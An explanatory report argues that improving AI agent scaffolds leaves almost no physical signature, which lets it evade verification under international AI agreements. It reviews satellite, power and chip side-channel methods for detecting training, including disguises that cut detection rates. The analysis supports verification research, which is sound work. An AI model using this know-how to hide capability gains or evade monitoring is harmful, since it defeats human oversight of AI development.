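# Why the development of AI agent software leaves no physical trace, and what verification can check instead

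## What a scaffold is and what an inspector looks for

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as repairing a fault in a program or filling in a spreadsheet, with a language model choosing each step. It consists of the model and a scaffold, which many papers call a harness. Companies produce the model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips. The scaffold is ordinary software that sends the model instructions, carries out the actions it proposes and returns the results.

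Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit or monitor the development of advanced AI. Under any such agreement, states would need a way to check what other states are doing. Most of the proposed checks concern the chips and computation used to build the model. But a developer can also make an agent more capable by rewriting its scaffold, and satellites and electricity meters would detect almost nothing of that work.

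### The model and the software around it

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model predicts text well. In a later stage of training, called post-training, they adjust the weights until the model follows instructions and solves problems. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference, which doesn't change the weights. The model takes in and produces text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Training compute, the usual measure of the effort behind a model, is the total number of arithmetic operations in its training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

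By itself, a model only continues a text. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for a system that works in a closed loop, acting on its surroundings, taking in the result and adjusting what it does next. The scaffold, not the model, determines which observations come in, which actions are available and how the system recovers from a failure.

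One of the smallest working scaffolds is mini-SWE-agent, an open-source program for software repair by researchers at Princeton and Stanford. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven scaffolds and printed its central loop. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows:

```
history = system prompt + description of the task
repeat:
    stop if the steps or the cost exceed the limit
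    reply = output of the model, given the whole history
    add the reply to the history
    for each command in the reply:
        run the command on the computer
        add its output to the history
    stop if the agent has signalled that it is finished
```

Larger scaffolds add detail to the lines of this loop. The system prompt is a standing text that describes the job, the rules and the format of replies. Tool definitions list the available actions and how to request each one. mini-SWE-agent offers one tool, the command line, while Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding product, offers 43.

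A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so a scaffold has to manage its memory. mini-SWE-agent lets its history grow until it reaches that limit. Most commercial scaffolds summarise older material, and OpenAI's Codex also keeps notes from one session to the next.

Other code deals with errors. Aider, an older open-source scaffold, checks the program after each edit and sends any errors back to the model, by default up to three times. Google's Gemini CLI stops after five identical tool calls, a sign that the agent is stuck. A scaffold can also have the model produce several answers and keep the best one (best-of-n sampling). Some scaffolds coordinate several agents. In Claude Code, a lead agent can hand parts of a job to other agents, each with its own copy of the relevant history, and then combine their findings.

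### One repair, step by step

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example in which Qwen Code, a scaffold from the Chinese company Alibaba, repairs software that is failing a test.

First, the scaffold sends the model the system prompt, the tool definitions and the task. The model replies with a request to run the test command. The scaffold runs it and adds the failure message to the history. In its next reply, the model notes that the failure is real and requests the relevant source files, which the scaffold reads from disk and adds to the history. The model then replies with a correction to one of the files, and the scaffold makes the change and runs the test again. If it fails, the scaffold adds the new error message to the history and the loop continues. Once all the tests pass, the model writes a closing answer and the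 loop ends. The model's weights stay the same throughout, while the text that the scaffold supplies changes from call to call.

That text goes back to the model in full at every call, so even a modest repair uses many tokens. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model. Successful repairs used an average of 7.2 tool calls and about 259,000 tokens, while failed ones used about 13 calls and 698,000 tokens.

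The fixed part of the text also adds many tokens, because it is sent again at every step. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) puts the system prompt and tool definitions at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source scaffold OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With one DeepSeek model on a set of hard repairs, Claude Code took 104 steps per task, so the fixed part alone used about 1.7 million tokens. mini-SWE-agent still used more tokens overall, because it took 141 steps and never shortened its history. A scaffold's design therefore affects how much chip time a task uses, but all of that time is for inference, not training.

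### Size and pace of change

The developers of mini-SWE-agent advertise "some 100 lines" of code. That figure covers only the core of the agent, according to PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page. Barbaste and colleagues put the whole program at roughly 5,000 lines. The source download for version 2.2.8 is 59.1 kilobytes, not counting the public libraries the program uses.

Full commercial scaffolds are much larger. Anthropic does not publish the source code of Claude Code, but it released the code by accident in March 2026. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the leak contained around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, and no model weights. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* reported that the code was in a 59.8-megabyte debugging file. Customers install a different file, so this figure gives only the order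 of magnitude of the program's size. The mid-sized model in the Qwen Code experiment has 80 billion weights, which fill 160 gigabytes at the common two bytes each, more than 2,500 times the size of the debugging file.

The table shows line counts from Barbaste and colleagues and release rates from Ben Sghaier and colleagues. The line counts are from July 2026, except the one for Claude Code, which is based on the March source. The release rates cover March 2025 to February 2026.

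| Scaffold | Approximate lines of code | Releases per week |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 5,000 | not measured |
| OpenHands | 80,000–110,000 | 1.5 (command-line version) |
| OpenCode | over 500,000 | 18.0 |
| Claude Code | over 500,000 | not measured |
| Gemini CLI | over 600,000 | 10.3 |
| Codex | 1.1 million | 12.4 |

An inspector can learn little about what an agent can do from the number of lines of code in its scaffold. Barbaste and colleagues found that about three fifths of OpenCode's code, excluding tests, belongs to its user interfaces and developer kit. They also found that mini-SWE-agent's reported scores on a standard set of software repairs fall in the same range as those of far larger systems.

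Liu and Han cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues for the statement that popular scaffolds ship more than two releases a day. In the underlying count, this is true only of OpenCode; Codex and Gemini CLI average between one and two. The totals also appear to include many preview builds, since only about 43 of Qwen Code's 288 releases were stable versions. Even so, scaffolds are released much more often than conventional software such as Microsoft's code editor VS Code, which averaged 0.8 releases a week over the same period.

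Release counts can also miss changes. Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenAI delivers Codex's prompts and some of its other settings from OpenAI's own servers, and can change them for each new model without releasing a new version of the program.

### The vocabulary of verification

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence in another's compliance, typically by detecting violations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on how well states can tell whether others are complying.

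Verification often begins with a declaration, in which a state lists its relevant sites, stocks and activities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, takes its framework partly from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear declarations for correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if it accurately describes what the listed sites contain and what happens there, and complete if there are no other relevant sites. Completeness is usually harder to establish, since inspectors have to search for undeclared sites.

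A state can do some of that search from outside the country it is observing. National technical means are the methods a state uses to monitor others by itself, such as satellite imaging and intercepting signals. Other methods need some help from the observed state. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that aircraft need access to its airspace and that monitoring electricity use needs the cooperation of its utilities.

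On-site inspection goes further by putting people inside the facility. Inspectors may regularly visit declared sites, or a treaty may let one party demand a challenge inspection at a place it suspects. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections, but Baker and colleagues, citing a 2021 source, report that none had taken place.

Remote monitoring depends on a physical signature, a measurable effect that stands out from the background and distinguishes a forbidden activity from permitted ones. Inspectors on site can also read documents and question staff, but this risks exposing secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that states fear exposing weaknesses in their military and industrial systems, companies fear losing their trade secrets, and nobody can guarantee what a human inspector will remember. He favours computer checks that reveal only their result.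 With scaffolds, the software to be inspected is itself the secret. Nolan noted that the leaked Claude Code source could allow a competitor to work out how the product functions and improve its own product.

### Why most proposals count chips and training compute

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification and found that the agreements rely largely on control of hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) explains that developers can make AI more capable by using more compute or by finding more efficient algorithms. The agreements focus on hardware partly because compute is the easier of the two to regulate, since it comes from chips, which an inspector can count.

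Few companies can make the most advanced chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce them, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory. A control regime could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. It would also have to prevent forbidden uses of registered chips and find any chips that states had already hidden. Compute accounting is verification that tries to match all use of large chip stocks to declared activities.

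Negotiators can also write a numerical limit on compute into a treaty. Four of the eight proposals cap the training compute of a single model, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. The lowest cap comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, three times that limit. The draft would also require monitoring of training runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, about a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips.

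It also sets a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on the post-training of models that exist before the treaty takes effect. The drafters reason that no one can stop people from using the many models whose weights are already public, but a treaty can still prevent large modifications through further training.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better algorithms as well as compute. Another of the eight proposals, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, however much compute they use. Such a rule could cover a new scaffold, but an inspector could not tell from compute records that anyone had written one.

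Changes to the scaffold do not count toward a limit on training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9×10^23 FLOP, just under the draft treaty's ceiling, and then spends a year improving the software around it, adding tools, better summaries of the history and a step that tests each answer before accepting it. The weights and the training total have not changed, and the post-training total is still zero. The developer has broken neither limit, yet the agent may now complete work that it could not do a year earlier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that prompting, best-of-n sampling and document retrieval can greatly alter the risk from a model without any additional training compute. The gains vary by model and task, and some new scaffolds bring none, but the treaty's count of training operations would be the same in every case.

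## Why writing a scaffold produces no detectable signal

An inspector who cannot find a new scaffold by counting training operations might still hope to detect its development through changes in electricity use, building temperature, network traffic or the equipment trade. Whether this is possible depends on what developers physically do when they write and test a scaffold, and on how much similar activity surrounds them.

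### Three conditions for a signature

An activity has a usable physical signature if and only if it causes a physical change (effect), the change is larger than the normal variation in whatever the inspector measures (size), and permitted activities do not cause the same change (specificity).

A large training run has a large physical effect. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that training the final version of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. xAI had installed gas turbines to power the data centre in Memphis, and researchers at the University of Tennessee found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. This evidence is less specific to training. The exhaust shows that the site uses a great deal of power, but it would look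 the same if the chips were answering customers' questions.

A more precise meter or a longer measurement period lets an inspector detect a smaller change. But even with a perfect instrument, an inspector can't distinguish between two activities that have the same physical effects. This is a particular problem for AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes computing power as much more dual-use (suited to both harmless and harmful purposes) than fissile material or even the machines that make DNA.

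### Electricity, heat, network traffic and supplies

Suppose twenty engineers spend a month improving a scaffold by hand. They rewrite its prompts, add tools and change how it summarises its history. Their laptops draw about 50 watts each, or about one kilowatt in total.

The engineers will probably have an AI agent help them write the code, and the agent will use electricity somewhere else. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated the electricity required for his own use of Claude Code over eight weeks. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens. His central estimate is 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 3 a day. Twenty people using it as heavily would need about 60 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as two American households. The data centre that runs the model uses this electricity,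 and it may be in another country and serves many other customers at the same time.

Writing a scaffold therefore affects electricity use, but the effect is too small to detect and is not specific to scaffolds. One kilowatt is well within the normal variation in an office building's power use, and a team writing any other software would use about the same amount.

An inspector learns little from measuring heat that the electricity meter doesn't already show, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. A seated person gives off about 100 watts, so the twenty engineers heat their office more than their laptops do. Ostrovsky explains that in a modern data centre, a liquid coolant carries heat from the servers to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. Someone measuring that heat from outside is looking for the same small change in load, but wind and air temperature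 also affect the measurement.

Network traffic doesn't reveal scaffold development either. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the 59.1-kilobyte source download of mini-SWE-agent takes about half a millisecond, and the 59.8-megabyte file from the Claude Code leak takes about half a second. The 160 gigabytes of weights in the Qwen Code experiment would take 21 minutes. Software teams exchange files of a few megabytes all day, usually over encrypted connections, so an outside observer can see how much data they send and when, but can't tell a new agent prompt from a correction to a payroll program.

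Scaffold work need not cause any change in the supply chain. Training a much larger model usually requires more chips, which someone has to manufacture, ship and install, but a developer can build a better scaffold with the laptops and the model already at hand. Customers download the new version, so no goods pass through customs.

Tracking AI chips would not fill this gap. Koopmanschap and Barten analysed only AI accelerators, the specialised chips in data centres, and left consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors to later research. A scaffold runs on an ordinary processor, so even a complete register of AI accelerators would omit the machines on which engineers write scaffolds and those on which most scaffolds run.

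### How much computation testing takes

Developers also test whether a change to the scaffold helps by running the scaffold with a model on a set of tasks, and the model needs AI chips. This chip use is the largest physical effect of scaffold work done by hand, so it is worth estimating, with assumptions that mostly err on the high side.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 642 software repairs for testing agents and reports how many tokens two Chinese models used per solved task. Kimi K3 used between 1.3 and 2.6 million, depending on the scaffold, and GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million. The estimate assumes 2 million tokens per task and a team that runs the whole set 100 times in a month.

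A hundred rounds is far more than the nine that Dan and colleagues needed to compare three models in three scaffolds. OpenCode averaged 18 releases a week, or about 77 a month, so a hundred rounds would be enough to test every version from a month on every task. A team could also try most of its changes on a few dozen tasks and save the full set for the promising changes.

The estimate assumes a model with 100 billion active parameters, the weights used to process each token. In many large models, these are only a fraction of the total. Each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP, so a token takes 2×10^11 FLOP. The estimate also assumes that the chips perform 2×10^11 FLOP per joule (one watt for one second). An H100 achieves about that at a fifth of its top speed, counting the power used by surrounding equipment.

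```
tokens:        642 tasks × 2 million tokens × 100 rounds = 1.28×10^11
computation:   1.28×10^11 tokens × 2×10^11 FLOP          = 2.6×10^22 FLOP
energy:        2.6×10^22 FLOP ÷ 2×10^11 FLOP per joule   = 1.28×10^11 joules

= 36 megawatt-hours
average power: 36 megawatt-hours ÷ 720 hours             = 50 kilowatts
```

Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent frontier model takes around 10^26 FLOP. The month of testing comes to 0.026% of that. At the same efficiency, the training run would use 139,000 megawatt-hours, an average of 64 megawatts if it lasted three months.

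The tests would draw fifty kilowatts, about as much as 41 average American households. That would be 0.05% of the load of a 100-megawatt data centre, and 0.005% at a one-gigawatt site. The largest sites are about a gigawatt. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the computing equipment at the biggest one, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw about 1,037 megawatts.

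The tests would keep about 50 H100s busy for the month. The draft treaty would make states register any group of 16 or more, but the team doesn't need its own group. It can rent time on registered chips or pay a commercial service for each call to a model.

The tests would produce little network traffic. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so even if the scaffold sent the full history over the network at every call, the total would be around 510 gigabytes. Spread over a month, that is 1.6 megabits per second, less than one high-definition video stream. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips so that the groups can exchange text but not the far larger volumes of data needed to train a model together. In one example, each group has 128 chips. Scaffold tests could continue under such a limit.

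### If the assumptions are wrong

The largest overestimate probably comes from treating every token as new. An agent sends its history back to the model at each step, and most of that history hasn't changed, so providers cache the results of processing it and reuse them. In Hausfather's log, 96% of the tokens were read from the cache. He assumed that each of these took 10% of the energy of a new token, the ratio at which AI companies price them, and tried 1% and 25% as bounds. With a 96% share and a 10% ratio, the month of tests would use about 4.9 megawatt-hours instead of 36, and the average draw would fall to 7 kilowatts, equivalent to about seven H100s.

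Estimates for real sessions give similar results. Hausfather's total works out at 0.19 joules per token, compared with one joule in the calculation above. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, used a different method, estimating the energy separately for input, cached input and output. His median Claude Code session used 41 watt-hours for 592,000 tokens, or 0.25 joules per token. At these two rates, the tests would use 7 to 9 megawatt-hours.

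The true figure could also be higher. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* assumes that an H100 serving customers runs at 10% of its top speed while drawing 1,050 watts, which is half the efficiency assumed here. The energy would also nearly double if the model used as many tokens as GLM-5.3, or if it had twice as many active parameters. The figure of 2 FLOP per parameter also leaves out the computation needed to relate each new token to the earlier text, which increases as the history grows.

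The highest published rate, 16.5 joules per token, is far above the others. It comes from a calculator by the writer Andy Masley, cited in The Climate Brink, that gives 459 watt-hours for a Claude Opus session of 100,000 tokens. Anthropic has published no energy figures per token, so nobody outside the company can say which estimate is closest. The table shows how much the result depends on the estimate used.

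| Version of the estimate | Energy (MWh) | Average power (kW) | Share of a 100 MW site | Share of a 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With caching | 4.9 | 7 | 0.007% | 0.0007% |
| As calculated above | 36 | 50 | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| Half the efficiency | 76 | 105 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Ten times higher | 360 | 500 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| At Masley's rate | 590 | 820 | 0.8% | 0.08% |

These figures exclude the ordinary processors that run the agent's commands. Dan and colleagues gave each task at most 50 minutes, so a hundred rounds would average no more than 74 sessions at a time. At 100 watts each, those sessions would add about 7 kilowatts.

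Whether an inspector could detect a change of this size depends on how much the load normally varies. Baker and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the training speed of Meta's Llama 3 model varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Proportionally, that variation is 20 to 40 times as large as the effect of the scaffold tests on a 100-megawatt site.

Measuring for longer helps to some extent, because random variation averages out. Suppose that the daily load of a 100-megawatt site varies at random around a steady average, with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. Over n days, the uncertainty in the average shrinks to 1 megawatt divided by the square root of n. A common standard for a clear detection is three times that uncertainty, so detecting an extra 50 kilowatts would take 3,600 days, or nearly ten years. If the extra load is actually 500 kilowatts, 36 days are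 enough. At a one-gigawatt site with the same relative variation, detecting even 500 kilowatts would take nearly ten years.

A tenfold error could make the tests large enough to measure at a smaller data centre, but only if nothing else changed there in the meantime. In practice, operators install chips, move work between sites and gain or lose customers. Power use is also only a loose measure of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that even a perfect meter could leave room for hidden work equal to 5.9% of a machine's declared capacity in the most favourable case and 116% in the worst.

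### What an alarm would mean

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much an inspector could learn from an unusual reading:

```
                               P(violation) × P(alarm if violation)
P(violation, given alarm)  =  --------------------------------------

P(alarm)
```

The denominator covers every way an alarm can happen, including the false ones.

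The monthly average load of a 100-megawatt site might vary for ordinary business reasons with a standard deviation of 5 megawatts. Suppose an inspector sets an alarm at a level that the load exceeds in 5.0% of normal months. Secret scaffold tests that add 50 kilowatts, a hundredth of the standard deviation, would raise the chance of an alarm from 5.0% to 5.1%.

Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer is breaking the agreement, and then the alarm goes off. The probability of a violation and an alarm is 0.10 × 0.051, or 0.0051. The probability of an alarm without a violation is 0.90 × 0.050, or 0.045. The total probability of an alarm is therefore 0.0501, and dividing 0.0051 by this total shows that the inspector's suspicion should rise from 10% to 10.2%.

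An alarm that rang in 90% of months with a violation and 1% of months without one would raise the same 10% suspicion to 91%. The difference comes from the ratio between the two alarm rates, which is 90 here and 1.02 for the scaffold tests. At 1.02, raising the suspicion from 10% to 50% would take 111 alarms in a row. Alarms at this site come about once in twenty months whether or not anyone is cheating, and every quiet month counts slightly in the developer's favour.

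If the tests used ten times as much power, the alarm rate would be 6.1% and the suspicion would rise to 12%, a larger change but hardly enough to justify accusing another state of breaking a treaty.

Even if a better meter showed exactly 50 kilowatts of additional inference, the inspector would still have to work out what the inference was for. Dan and colleagues note that practitioners use scores on this kind of benchmark to choose between models and scaffolds, and suggest running their 642 tasks as a routine check that an agent product still works. A bank comparing two products before buying one could run the same tasks, with the same model, as a developer secretly improving a scaffold. Both would use about the same amount of electricity and produce the same kind of traffic. They would differ in what they did with the results, which no meter can measure.

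### Why inspectors would count chips instead

An inspector looking for undeclared AI work could in principle track any resource the work requires. Baker and colleagues compare six such resources on two properties that make tracking less intrusive. A specialised resource has few uses outside large-scale AI, so inspectors can track it without looking into many unrelated activities. A resource with a large physical footprint is hard to hide.

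| Resource | Specialised to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (high-end AI chips) | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Water for cooling | No | Varies |

Only chips do well on both. Electricity has a large footprint because it requires power plants, but it has many other uses, and it is hard to trace a plant's output to every customer. The amount of water data centres use for cooling ranges from very little to a great deal.

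The comparison has no row for scaffolds. The closest category is algorithms, which Baker and colleagues illustrate with model designs and training methods. Like these, a scaffold takes up almost no space. It is probably less specialised than they are, since much of its code, such as the parts that search files, retry failed commands and keep logs, also appears in ordinary software.

Counting chips works best for large projects, and Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to these. They define large-scale use as the work of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. The scaffold tests, at about 50 chips for one month, are well below that. They exclude smaller uses partly because checking them would mean intruding into smaller computing facilities and even people's own computers. Another reason is that inspectors often rely on random samples and approximations, which may not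 separate a small violation from statistical noise. They write that sensors measuring physical quantities such as power would probably not be reliable for small-scale use of frontier models, because that use could fall within the sensors' margins of error.

They see an advantage in leaving out small-scale use, since this limits how far governments can reach into ordinary computing. But they acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous without running at large scale. An agent with a much better scaffold would be an example if one copy could do serious harm.

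Research on training methods is also hard to detect, though it is easier to detect in one respect. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* found that about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites this result and calls a group of chips that small "effectively undetectable", because Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such groups. The same amount of computation would be enough for about four rounds of the scaffold tests.

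However, many ideas for training methods work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. To find out whether an idea will improve a frontier model, a developer has to try it at a larger scale, and Scher points out that this makes the work easier to detect. A scaffold doesn't need to be scaled up in this way, because the developer tests it from the start on the finished model that customers will use. The cost of a test depends on the number and length of the tasks, not on the cost of training a new model.

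### Scaffold work that does leave a footprint

Everything so far applies to scaffolds that people write by hand around a model with fixed weights. Other ways of improving an agent use more computation.

Developers can automate the search for a better scaffold. A model proposes a change, a program tests it on a set of tasks, and the model uses the results to propose the next change. This can continue day and night. If the search tried 10,000 versions on all 642 tasks in a month, it would use 2.6×10^24 FLOP and draw an average of 5 megawatts. That would be 5% of the load of a 100-megawatt site and would occupy about 5,000 H100s, enough that inspectors with access to the site's records might well ask for an explanation. Testing each version on a small sample of tasks could take far less compute. In either case, the extra load would be ordinary inference, which the operator could attribute to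 new customers.

A successful scaffold can also raise electricity use. Hausfather estimates that each of his prompts to Claude Code used about 150 watt-hours, roughly 600 times as much as a typical question to a chatbot. If millions of people switch from chatbots to agents, data centres will use noticeably more power. But that increase comes after the scaffold's release, and a price cut or a new model could have the same effect.

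Training a model to suit its scaffold, unlike writing the scaffold, leaves the same traces as other training. A developer can have the model attempt many practice tasks inside the scaffold, using its actual tools and prompts, and adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. During this post-training, the weights change, the chips exchange weight updates, and the operations count towards any limit on training compute. The month of scaffold tests exceeds the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty would start to monitor training, but that rule would not apply because the tests are inference.

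Larger runs of such training are easier to detect. A run of 10^21 FLOP needs no more computation than the small experiments that Scher considers undetectable. A developer could also train a model once to work well with a scaffold and then keep improving the scaffold by hand. Only the training would count towards the limit.

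## What satellites, power meters and network sensors have been shown to detect

A month of scaffold tests would, by calculation, add too little load for a meter to detect, and the load would look like any other inference. Studies using instruments offer a separate check. Since 2024, researchers have estimated the power of data centres from satellite images, clamped probes to the cables of AI chips and recorded the encrypted traffic of working agents.

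### The first list of methods

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden data centres and training runs. Five of them need little or no help from the suspected state: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowing.

Satellites photograph data centres' cooling units and detect the heat from their chips in infrared. Analysts can estimate a site's computation from its electricity use, though a state may have to obtain the grid data by espionage. Customs records can show that a region is importing more AI chips than its declared data centres need, and banks can flag large purchases of such chips.

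The precedents come from other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to plan inspections, and economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported economic growth. Neither example shows how small an AI project these methods could detect. Wasil and colleagues warned that coarse energy readings may catch only large violations.

### Data centres seen from orbit

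Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres, which amounts to a test of the satellite method. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, its staff look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. In images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better, they can count the fans on each cooling unit. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove. The power of the computing equipment follows from that:

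```
computing power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
```

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts by standard conversions. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 237 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 199,000 H100s.

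Where Epoch AI had a reference figure, such as the number of chips, the model's predictions were 77% to 118% of it. The group expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it tuned the model partly on the same reference figures, so errors at new sites could be larger. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and arrived at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside.

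Finding a site can be harder than measuring it. Epoch AI often starts from news reports, permits and company statements. Its analysts had read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched images of the county and found buildings like those at another Amazon site in Indiana. On 3 December 2026, the group estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database is incomplete partly because the group concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States. In a country that publishes no permits, analysts would have to rely much more on satellite images.

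Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips, partly because secret data centres may be hard to detect. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise relies on chip registration, whistleblowers and inspections to find networks of small sites.

Satellite images also don't show who is using the chips or for what. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site, but marks this as speculation. The estimate of the site's power is uncertain by a factor of 1.4 either way, which gives a range of 169 to 332 megawatts. The width of that range is more than 3,000 times the estimated power draw of the scaffold tests.

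### Telling training from inference

An instrument closer to the chips can show more about what they are doing. In a training step, the chip runs the model on a batch of text, works out how each weight should change and updates the weights. Inference only runs the model. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update leaves the clearest mark, a brief but deep dip in power. They attribute the dip to the chip's memory, which probably limits the speed of the update.

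Researchers clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling. A classifier trained on labelled examples distinguished AI training, inference and non-AI activity with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not among those examples. The method requires physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site.

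Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, memory use and power. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop model to the data-centre B200. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It also flagged about 3% of the other work as training, so a site that ran 10,000 permitted jobs could expect around 300 false alarms. The operator controls the software that reads these sensors, so the method also needs hardware that prevents false readings. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the necessary protections do not yet exist.

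A meter on a building's power input would be easier to install than a probe on every chip, but it measures everything in the building at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for such a meter. In large training runs, many chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in a rhythm. The method tracks this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down.

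With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The recordings were simulated, and one training run made up nine tenths of the AI load in them. The program detects the rhythm, so other equipment with a similar cycle would cause false alarms.

### When the operator wants to deceive

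In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that classifying chip activity from measurements such as power was "likely difficult" if a well-resourced state wanted to deceive the inspectors. They thought it would be more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code, which would give them correctly labelled examples.

The later experiments give some support to the first part of this judgement. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise, each on a classifier trained without examples of it. Detection fell below 90% for five of them, and accuracy in the hardest cases was between 43% and 87%. Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 recordings of disguised training and detected at least 99% of it for three of their four disguises. For the fourth, they detected 48–88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule for detecting the weight update raised this to at least 98%.

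Disguising training also slowed it by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings at the simulated building meter, but the program still detected at least 87% of such runs over a whole day. Kimpson and colleagues found that in small-scale training, this disguise increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93–267%.

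Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an approach that Scher and Thiergart had outlined. The inspector records permitted work on the operator's own chip, then flags anything that differs, without needing examples of forbidden work. On one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the method depends on complete and honest reference recordings. With one faulty set, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work, so its normal operation would not have alerted the inspector to the problem.

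These results are more encouraging than the 2024 judgement, but they come from single chips, small servers and a simulation. The researchers also played the opponent themselves and tried a limited number of disguises, whereas a state could have its own engineers spend years preparing.

Power measurements are better for identifying the type of computation than for estimating the amount, because the energy per operation varies with the kind of calculation. Kimpson and colleagues showed that, on Nvidia A100 chips, hidden work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity could fit within the same total energy as honest work.

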